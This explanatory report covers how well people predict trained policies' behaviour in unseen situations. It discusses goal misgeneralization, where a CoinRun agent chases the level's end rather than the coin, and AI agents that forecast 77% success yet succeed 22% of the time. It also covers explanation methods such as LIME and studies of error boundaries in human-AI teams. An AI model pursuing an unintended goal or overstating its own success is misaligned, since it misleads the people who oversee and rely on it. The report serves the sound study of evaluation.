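# Can people predict how a trained policy will behave in new situations?

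## Policies, new situations and what there is to predict

A policy is the rule by which an agent, such as a program or robot, chooses what to do in each situation. Programmers can write this rule by hand, but it is now more often a neural network trained on examples of good behaviour or by trial and error with a numerical reward. People generally cannot tell from the network's parameters what it will do next, so they judge a trained policy largely by watching it in some situations before using it in others. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and human-computer interaction have run controlled experiments, many of them between 2018 and 2024, to find out how well people predict a policy's behaviour in situations they haven't watched, and what improves their predictions.

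Users, operators and developers need to predict different things about a policy. A user who delegates a task wants to know whether it will get done. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with a software engineer who asks how likely a coding agent is to succeed before she gives it a repair. An operator who supervises a robot needs to know what the arm will do next, early enough to stop it. A developer who approves a release has to judge behaviour across uses that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one attempt to preview how a candidate model may behave in realistic conversations. A month later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had revealed failures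 that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access while it built new tests.

### A grid with four rooms

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world in which the difficulty is easy to see. Walls divide the grid into four rooms connected by doors, and the agent always starts in the top-left room during training. In this report's version, which adds some figures for arithmetic, each room measures five squares by five, four doorways join the rooms in a ring, and a marker shows the goal, which is always in the far corner of the bottom-right room during training.

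The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to that field, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment. In the grid, the state consists of the agent's square and the marker's square. (An agent that can see only its own room receives an observation, which is a partial description of the state.) An action is one move: up, down, left or right. The policy, written $\pi$, assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action if it leaves something to chance. The reward is a number that depends on what happens at each step, say 1 for reaching the marker and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total. A rollout is one recorded run, the sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. Its probability is

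$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describes how the environment responds to a move, and $T$ is the number of steps. The formula makes plain what an observer cannot see. If $\rho_0$ puts all its weight on the top-left room, then the policy's choices in states that no run from there ever reaches do not enter into any rollout, and no amount of watching will reveal them.

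If the agent now starts in the top-right room, $\rho_0$ has changed but $\pi$ has not. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a policy trained, or in which people observed it, and those it encounters later. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines it more formally as a mismatch between the joint distributions of states, observations, actions and rewards before and after a change in how the interaction is generated. The starting state is one of five components that can change. Situations like those in training are in-distribution, and situations that differ from them in a way that may matter for the policy are out-of-distribution. A situation can be new to an observer without being new to the policy. For example, if the agent trained in all four rooms,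 the top-right room is still new to someone who has only watched runs from the top-left.

### Many policies, one set of rollouts

Suppose the agent always starts in the top-left corner square and always takes the same shortest route of 20 moves, down through the bottom-left room and across to the marker. The grid has 104 squares (four rooms of 25, plus the doorways), and the route covers 21 of them. On the other 83, any of the four moves is consistent with what an observer has seen. So $4^{83}$, or roughly $10^{50}$, deterministic policies produce the same training rollout, even if the marker never moves.

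The number overstates the problem, since nearly all of these policies are gibberish that no sensible training procedure would return. Learning favours some regularities over others. But several quite reasonable rules survive, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out three for a policy that has learned to solve a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. Carried over to the four rooms, they look like this:

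| Policy | Start top-left, as in training | Start top-right | Start top-left, marker moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the marker | Reaches the marker | Reaches the marker | Reaches the marker |
| Goes to the bottom-right corner | Reaches the marker | Reaches the marker | Stops at the empty corner |
| Follows a memorised route, moves at random off it | Reaches the marker | Wanders | Stops at the empty corner |

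The training column is the same in every row. Langosco and colleagues also computed, for each kind of run, the probability that it came from an agent heading for some goal square rather than from an arbitrary rule. For the training run, the probability was 0.9999. A policy that had memorised the route would produce the same run and so get the same probability. The memorising policy's probability dropped to 0.0674 only when the starting position changed.

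Langosco and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin", "go right" and "go to the end wall" had all fitted training equally well. To distinguish the last two, the researchers had to build levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent passed through it all 114 times it reached it.

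Even seeing everything a policy can do in one task may not be enough to predict how it will behave in another. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy an expert policy for a simulated taxi, which must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They compared the networks on a task of five deliveries using a model checker, software that works out every state a policy can reach and with what probability. 82 of the networks behaved identically, reaching the same states, making the same moves and always completing the task. The researchers then took five such policies, whose networks gave different weight to the inputs, and lengthened the task. Nobody could have told these five apart by watching them make five deliveries, but at seven deliveries their probabilities of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.176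 and 0.94.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that the deep reinforcement learning agents it tested decided poorly in states only slightly different from the usual ones, even though watching such agents gives an impression of general understanding. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training domain. The paper gives examples from medical imaging, language processing and other fields in which such models behaved very differently in use.

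Newer robots have this problem too. *RageVLA* (November 2026) covers policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It reports that recent models succeed well over 90% of the time on LIBERO, the standard simulated test of such policies, and that earlier ones score close to zero once the objects move or the task changes, because they have learned to replay trajectories. An operator who had watched only the standard test would badly overestimate performance after such changes. But *Libra-VLA* (2026), trained only on the unaltered tasks, averaged 79.5% on a different set of altered tests, with changes to camera angle, lighting, layout and the robot's starting position. Training rollouts alone therefore don't show whether a policy will succeed or fail in new conditions.

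### Four targets of prediction

Someone who asks what an agent will do from the top-right room may want to know its next action, whether it will succeed, what goal it is pursuing, or what range of tasks it can do. Studies differ in which of these they ask people to predict, and a good score on one does not imply a good score on the others.

The next action is the easiest to check. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define the test as predicting the next one or more moves, and they point out its weaknesses: people can often guess the answer, and an agent that takes thousands of actions may remain a puzzle to someone who can call each one. Success or failure needs only an agreed criterion, here whether the agent ends on the marker. To ask about the goal, researchers typically offer a list of candidates, and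 Gyevnar and Towers recommend training a separate agent on each candidate reward so that there is a known right answer. (That helps, though CoinRun is a warning that the reward used in training and the goal the agent ends up pursuing can differ.)

The range of tasks a policy can do depends on its ability, which is separate from its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts what a model could do after some tuning among its capabilities, but treats a goal as consistent with the model's behaviour only if the model already carries it out without further tuning. For example, an agent that always heads for the bottom-right corner may have all the skill it needs to reach a marker elsewhere. The range of tasks is especially hard to predict for large language models, because being able to do a hard task doesn't guarantee being able to do an easier one. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report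 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international review of AI safety, notes that systems may solve advanced problems and still struggle with simpler ones.

In the grid, an observer can be right about one of the four and wrong about another. Suppose she has watched the training runs and believes that the agent looks for the marker, when it actually goes to the corner. She correctly predicts success from a start in the top-right room, and nothing will expose her mistake about the goal until the marker moves. She may also get the outcome right and the action wrong. Having only seen the agent arrive through the bottom-left room, she expects it to go back left and rejoin the familiar route, but it goes straight down through the nearer door. With a faulty policy, she might predict the action correctly but not the outcome, because the agent walks to the doorway as she expected,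 then turns round and walks back until time runs out.

Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict the outcome. If a door that was open in training is now closed, an agent that seeks the marker may push against the door for the rest of the run. And an observer who correctly predicts success from every room of this grid has not yet learned how the agent will do in a grid with six rooms, or in one where it must first fetch a key. That may be acceptable to a user with a single task to delegate, but not to a developer approving a release, who mainly needs to know the range of tasks the agent can handle.

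### Accuracy, chance and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It means little unless it is compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of blind guessing. Blind guessing is right 25% of the time when predicting which of four possible moves a policy will make next, and 50% of the time when predicting whether it will succeed or fail. These figures assume that the guesser has no idea which answers are common, which is rarely true.

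Suppose a test has 100 questions, one for each run, with 25 runs starting in each room. The agent succeeds in 25 of the runs from the top-left room, 20 from the bottom-left, 20 from the bottom-right and 5 from the top-right, for a total of 70. One participant answers "it will succeed" every time. She is right 70 times, well above the 50 expected from tossing a coin, but she could have given the same answers without ever seeing the agent. A second participant, who predicts success from the two left-hand rooms and failure from the two right-hand ones, is also right 70 times.

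| Participant | Right on the 70 successes | Right on the 30 failures | Accuracy | Mean of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "succeed" | 70 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 70% | 50% |
| Goes by the side of the grid | 45 (64%) | 25 (83%) | 70% | 74% |

His rule is crude, but he knows something about where the policy fails and she doesn't. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, but the average of the two success rates, in the last column, does. Researchers can also choose test cases so that half of them are failures, which lowers the accuracy of always giving the same answer to 50%, or report how much more accurate people are than a guesser who always gives the most common answer. Gyevnar and Towers recommend adding a group that receives no explanation, to reveal whether performance is close to random or biased in certain cases.

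Calibration, which is a separate matter, is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Of the predictions someone makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should come true. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, built a game in which players forecast how well GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, would do on various questions. One player received feedback that the same answers would have scored better with much less confidence. AI agents that forecast their own success can also be overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found some that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Forecasts can also be too low. In *rTaste* (October 2026), a test of AI research agents, GPT-6 Astra gave its events higher probabilities than the rates at which they occurred, and Claude Fable 5.1 gave lower ones.

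The Brier score is a common measure of the accuracy of stated probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. In the example above, a participant who always says "100%" scores 0.30. A participant who always says "70%" scores 0.21 and is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't distinguish between the rooms. A participant who gives each room its true rate (100%, 80%, 80% and 20%) is just as well calibrated and scores 0.12.

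A forecast that always states the overall success rate can be hard to beat. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) tested forecasts of whether AI agents would answer questions correctly. The unadjusted forecasts scored 0.2374, worse than the constant forecast's 0.2145. Adjusting them against past results brought the score to 0.1797. But giving each kind of task its own average success rate, with no information about the individual question, reached 0.1836, nearly 89% of the same improvement over the constant forecast.

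## Testing whether people can predict a model's output

Many of the controlled tests of prediction use classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a few categories. A classifier is about the simplest kind of policy, since it receives one input, gives one output and stops. Experimenters can ask a person for many predictions in one sitting and check each one against the model's output. But in several early tests, people scored high for reasons that had little to do with understanding the model.

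### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined two tests of whether explanations work, which later studies adapted. An explanation is anything that presents a model's behaviour in terms a person can understand, such as a list of the words that most influenced the output. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output.

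Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned counterfactual simulation into a prediction task. They altered the inputs themselves and asked people what the model would do with the altered versions, because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers than people's own edits. (Some other experiments do let participants edit the inputs.) If $f$ is the model, $x$ an input and $x'$ an altered version of it, then a person in a forward test predicts $f(x)$, and a person in a counterfactual test sees $x$ and $f(x)$ and predicts $f(x')$. The score in either test is the share of predictions $\hat{y}_i$ that match the model's output:

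$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = f(x_i)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the altered input if the test is counterfactual. To measure what an explanation $e$ adds, researchers compare a predictor's scores without and with it. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor $P$ first answers from $(x, f(x), x')$ and then from $(x, f(x), e, x')$.

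The formula doesn't include the correct answer to the underlying question. For example, one film review in Hase and Bansal's materials starts with "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The review was positive, but the model classified it as negative, so participants had to answer "negative" to be right, whatever they thought of the review. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of image classifiers for birds, also distinguishes predicting the model's output from knowing the correct answer. People can name the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake, or predict the mistake without knowing the bird.

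Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe a test in which people see two explanations and choose the better one. This test shows which explanation people prefer, but no choice can be proved wrong, since nobody compares the choices with what the model does.

### LIME, Anchor and prototypes

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results:

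$$f(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j z_j$$

For a review, $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_j$ estimates how far that word pushes the model towards "positive". In the review about teenage boys, "look" had a weight of 0.15 and "best" 0.10, while "teenagers", "they" and "cynical" had −0.08, −0.12 and −0.18. These weights add up to −0.13. Adding the starting value $w_0$ of 0.54 gives 0.41, which is below one half, so LIME's approximation classifies the review as negative, as the model does.

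Anchor looks for a short rule that is enough to determine the model's output. If the rule is that the review contains the word "bittersweet", the model will very probably give the same output for any similar review that contains it. The rule gives no information about the model's output for reviews without the word.

A prototype model classifies an input by comparing it with a stored set of typical cases for each category (40 for the reviews). It converts the input $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$ and scores each category by its closest stored case $p$, using the similarity $e^{-\lVert g(x)-p\rVert^2}$. The explanation is the closest case and the words that contributed most to the match. Unlike LIME and Anchor, which describe a network from outside, prototypes are part of the network, so if people predict better with prototypes, the gain might come partly from a network that is easier to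 predict.

The fourth explanation was a series of small edits to the input that ends when the model's output changes, which Hase and Bansal call a decision boundary explanation. The fifth combined the other four.

### Two rounds of predictions

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a neural network would classify sentences from film reviews. Others predicted whether a second network, given tabular data such as a person's age and education, would classify that person as earning more than $50,000 a year. Ten participants returned for another test with different data and a different kind of explanation. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests, each using one kind of explanation.

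The forward test had four phases:

1. The participant studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. She predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. She returned to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. She predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again, still without looking back.

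The estimated effect of the explanations is the difference between a participant's accuracy in the two prediction phases. The counterfactual test had no separate learning phases. For each of up to 32 inputs, participants saw the true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. They then repeated the task with explanations of the original outputs.

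Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice. By then the participants had thought about every test item once, and in the forward test they had read the examples twice. No group repeated the rounds without explanations. But practice should help about equally with every kind of explanation, so it can't easily explain why one kind did better than another.

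### Four ways to get a misleading score

The simplest way to inflate scores on a prediction test is to show people explanations that reveal the answer. Anyone who sees the LIME explanation above can work out the output by comparing 0.41 with 0.5, without having learned anything about the model. Three earlier studies asked people to predict outputs for the same inputs whose explanations they were shown. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining only the learning examples in the forward test and only the original inputs in the counterfactual test.

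People also learn from examples without explanations, so participants who study 16 explained examples and then predict 75% of outputs correctly might have done just as well from the examples alone. The first two phases therefore leave out explanations for comparison. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier evaluation had included this comparison.

A third problem is that models are usually right. The two networks correctly classified 81% of the reviews and 83% of the tabular records in their test data, so a person who ignored the model and gave the true answer would match it about four times in five. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that correct positives, correct negatives, false positives and false negatives were equally common, which lowers the score for always giving the true answer to 50%. They also made sure that the output changed for half of the altered inputs in the counterfactual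 test. This makes the test of explanations fairer, but it also means the scores don't estimate how often people would predict the model correctly in everyday use, where its mistakes are rarer.

Finally, letting people skip hard inputs can inflate their scores. Suppose an Anchor rule applies to 5 of 100 inputs and always gives the right output for those. Someone who answers only when the rule applies scores 100%, but if she has to answer every time and tosses a coin for the other 95, her expected score is 52.5%. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, but a later paper doesn't. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests language models' explanations of their own answers, and computes precision only over the altered questions for which an explanation implies an answer.

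### What the explanations added

Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly 62.7% of the time on text and 70.7% of the time on tabular data. The table shows the change in percentage points after explanations, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two split the same responses by test type, combining text and tabular data.

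| Explanation | Text | Tabular data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

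Only the two results in bold, LIME on tabular data and prototypes in counterfactual tests, are statistically significant. No explanation significantly improved forward simulation across the two kinds of data. Even the two significant results are not very secure, because the table contains 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold we would expect one to look significant by chance if no explanation had any effect. But most of the intervals extend about ten points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement of five points, and it is better evidence against large, dependable benefits than against small ones.

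Prototypes may have helped in the counterfactual test but not the forward test because the forward test relied more on memory. In the counterfactual test, participants saw the explanation next to the altered input. In the forward test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some said this was difficult.

Hase and Bansal's individual items give some idea of when an explanation helps. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made other changes, but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given both words positive weights, which suggested the output would stay the same, and it did. With LIME or prototype explanations, 5 of 6 responses were correct, up from 3 of 6. In another review, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human events" became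 "devoid events", and the output changed from positive to negative. Anchor's rule no longer applied, because it required the word "bittersweet". LIME had given every word in the review a small weight, including the three that changed. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after explanations, and no method improved accuracy. In both cases, participants needed to know which changes would alter the output, and they couldn't necessarily learn that from an explanation of why the original output was positive.

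Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had given its output. These ratings did not predict whether the explanation helped. When an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4, the chance of a correct prediction differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on text and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. Composite explanations were among the highest rated on both kinds of data, but they raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on tabular data. The intervals allow for a modest link between ratings and helpfulness, but the results mean that researchers can't use ratings in place of a prediction test.

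### Replacing the participants with machines

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and most compare only a few explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called SimEvals for screening explanations before testing them with people. For each kind of explanation, SimEvals trains a separate neural network, the agent, to do the participant's task from the same information. If the agent can't learn to predict the model from an explanation, people probably can't either.

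They compared their agents with Hase and Bansal's results on tabular data. The table shows accuracy after training on different numbers of examples.

| Information | Agent, 16 examples | Agent, 100 examples | Agent, 1,000 examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, complete | 94.2% | 100% | 100% | 81.9% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% | 91.8% | 96.3% | not tested |
| Anchor | 89.2% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 75.8% |
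| No explanation | 82.3% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 70.7% |

The agents predicted best with complete LIME explanations, second best with Anchor and worst with no explanation, the same order as for people. This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents had an easier task, because they received the explanation of the very input whose output they had to predict, and complete LIME explanations include LIME's own estimate of that output. Hase and Bansal had designed their test to avoid this leak. Agents given only LIME's weights did worse than agents given Anchor rules after 16 or 100 examples, and did better only with 1,000. The figures for people also combine forward and counterfactual tests, whereas the agents did only forward simulation.

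Chen and colleagues' own experiments with people support SimEvals better. In one, participants saw the measurements and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether the model's price would rise if the furniture were longer. Agents reached 99.7% accuracy with LIME explanations, and between 60% and 65% with two other kinds of explanation or none. People reached 69.4% with LIME and between 41% and 49% otherwise. The agents' results correctly identified LIME as the only explanation that helped, but did not predict how well people would do with it. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose what to test on people, not to replace the test.

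More recent work often uses a large language model as the participant, which needs no training for the task. *ConSim* (2025) does this to compare explanations at a much larger scale, but notes that simulated users don't replace studies with people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated and extended that work and found that the language models' predictions depended very little on the explanations.

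The clearest sign was that the language models still predicted more than 70% of outputs correctly on several datasets when the prompt contained only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanation or examples of the model's behaviour. The model had got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it must also have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes. The language models were apparently classifying the texts themselves and often making the same mistakes as the model. Balancing the test items stops people from succeeding by always giving the true answer, but it doesn't stop a simulator from succeeding in this way.

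Adding explanations changed few of people's predictions. In one comparison using the categories dentist, physician and surgeon, one explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with both methods. Explanations made the most difference on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helped less.

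*ConSim* had tried to solve this problem by replacing category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the language model would have to learn from the explanations what each label meant. Poché and colleagues showed that this lets an explanation score well just by revealing what the labels stand for. They tested a worthless explanation that gives only the name of the predicted category, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0", and it scored higher than every real explanation. They recommend including a baseline of this kind, using more of the model's mistakes as test items, and choosing tasks that a language model can't already solve.

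The experiments used only models with up to 15 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, and one of the four models showed a different pattern from the others. Stronger models might make more use of the explanations, or they might be even better at the tasks without them and so benefit less.

Another reason for caution is that tests using only language models can greatly overestimate how much explanations help people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Language models that did the same task with a wider set of explanations improved by an average of about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people had answered, the language model made the same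 prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if both had guessed at random.

### Correct predictions without the right rule

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who predict a model's output well have understood the model, using an artificial task whose rule the researchers knew. The 200 participants saw wavy lines and had to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether one particular stretch of the line contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), hidden among similar random bumps. The explanation was coloured highlighting that showed where to look but not the class, so it could appear next to the test item without giving away the answer. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

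Average accuracy was 69% when the highlighting was in exactly the right place, compared with 50% by chance. It fell to 54.4% when only 70% of the highlighted stretch was correct. The 69% average doesn't describe a typical participant. Of the 51 people with fully correct highlighting, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 right, which would happen less than 1% of the time by guessing, while many of the others stayed near 50%. Baer and colleagues then asked everyone what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned to connect a shape under the highlighting with a class, which would stop working if the highlighting was missing or wrong.

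How well people appear to understand a model also depends on which test questions the experimenters choose. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers without explanations was 82% when the altered question replaced a word such as "all" with "some", and 36% when it reversed an assumption behind the original question. Many participants expected the model to give the same answer again, which works well for small changes but not for important ones.

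Hase and Bansal's tests provide limited evidence about whether people can predict how a model will behave in new conditions. In their forward test, the examples and the test items came from the same dataset, so the items were new to the participants but in-distribution for the model. Their counterfactual test went beyond the dataset, but it did so by making arbitrary changes. It replaced words with related words or changed one to three facts about a person at random, and it often produced sentences that no reviewer would write. Hase and Bansal argue that people should be able to predict what the model does even with such items, but success on them is weak evidence that a person could predict the effect of a change that really happens, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or a bank lending to a new group of customers.

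## Mental models of AI teammates

Someone who works with a classifier can usually see its output, so she only has to predict whether it is correct. If a system classifies a patient as unlikely to return to hospital within a month, a doctor must decide whether to act on that or go through the records herself. Her decision depends partly on what she has learned about when the system makes mistakes. That knowledge is part of her mental model of the system, the internal picture she uses to predict what it will do.

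### Beliefs, trust and reliance

The idea of mental models comes from cognitive psychology, where Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in a 1983 book that people understand the world by building working models of it. Donald Norman applied the idea to machines. According to *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), he held that users form rough approximations of a system and revise them as they use it, and that designers have to bring these approximations closer to the real system. Team researchers extended the idea to members' beliefs about their task and each other. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, notes that human teams with better shared models tend to perform better, but that it is unclear how far this applies to teams that include AI.

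A mental model consists of beliefs about the system. Trust is a willingness to depend on it, and reliance is actually depending on it. A doctor may know which patients the system gets wrong and still accept all its advice because she has no time to check. Or she may believe it is right only 70% of the time for a certain kind of patient and accept its advice anyway, because she would do worse herself. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) uses the established terms misuse, for relying on an AI when one shouldn't, and disuse, for failing to rely on it when one should.

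Researchers often distinguish a functional mental model, which covers what a system does and how to use it, from a structural one, which also covers how it works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether structural knowledge helps people catch errors. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence, and they planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. Half the participants watched a video of about four minutes on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a video of about nine minutes that also explained how it worked.

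The people who had seen the longer video knew more about the system and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that feeling they understood the assistant made them trust it too much. This is one small experiment, and its pilot with eight people had the opposite result, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the functional group and 11% of those accepted by the structural group. The mistakes were also planted at a fixed rate, so an explanation of how the assistant generates text probably did little to help people predict where they would appear. Still, the result suggests that someone who can describe how a system works may not know when to doubt it. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, which studied people playing a game with an AI partner, also concludes that understanding the technology isn't enough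 and that people need to analyse its behaviour.

### The error boundary

The part of a mental model that matters most for accepting or rejecting advice concerns the error boundary, the line between the inputs an AI system handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as a function. If $h(x)$ is the AI's recommendation for input $x$, then

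$$f(x, h(x)) = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } h(x) \text{ is correct} \\ F & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The error boundary is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates inputs that the AI puts in different categories. A person's mental model of the error boundary is a second function, $m(x') \to \{T, F\}$, that picks out the inputs on which she trusts the AI to be right. The prime indicates that she may see different features from the AI. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets, a fact missing from his electronic record, while the AI has his latest test results. She accepts bad advice where $m$ is true and $f$ is false, and rejects good advice where $m$ is false and $f$ is true.

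Bansal and colleagues studied what makes an error boundary easy to learn. They hired workers online, 25 for each version of the experiment, to play a game in which objects of various shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended a label, "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the label or press a button marked "Compute", which always gave the right one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to do Marvin's job and could earn more only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

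If $p$ is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, accepting pays off on average when

$$4p - 16(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.8.$$

One worker's choices illustrate how people learn when to override Marvin, which was wrong about every small circle. After a costly mistake, she began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its labels for small blue ones. She later learned to override those too, then slipped on another small red circle. She worked out that colour was irrelevant only after about 45 objects, and from then on she chose correctly. Her early mental model of Marvin's errors was too narrow. Other workers could make the opposite error, for example by distrusting Marvin on all small shapes.

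The researchers varied the complexity of the rule behind Marvin's mistakes, from simple rules such as "red and square" to more complex ones such as "red and square, or small and circle". Teams earned more when the rule was simple, and they generally earned less when objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. But with the number of features held constant, adding conditions to a single rule ("small, red and square") went with higher scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

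They also varied how reliably the rule predicted mistakes. In the cleanest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the rule and right about all the others. In two noisier versions, it was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule but still right about all the others. Workers found these harder but improved over time. In the last version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't. Here the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

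The payoffs may explain some of that failure. In the last version, a worker who knew the rule perfectly would earn on average only $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent for accepting a label the rule didn't cover, compared with 4 cents in the cleanest version. Workers therefore had less to gain from learning the rule, and each unexpected loss of 16 cents gave them a reason to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to remove people who weren't trying. This may have removed some who tried and couldn't find the rule, which would make error boundaries look easier to learn than they are.

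Research since then hasn't settled which kinds of error are hardest for people to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

### When the less accurate AI makes the better team

Suppose a worker can choose between two versions of Marvin, with the payoffs above. The first is 80% accurate and wrong about all small circles, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. The second is 90% accurate, but its 10 mistakes follow no pattern she can see. The table shows her earnings per 100 objects.

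| AI | Accepts every label | Uses what she knows about its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, wrong about small circles | 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents | 80 × 4 = **320 cents** |
| 90% accurate, no visible pattern | 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents | 200 cents |

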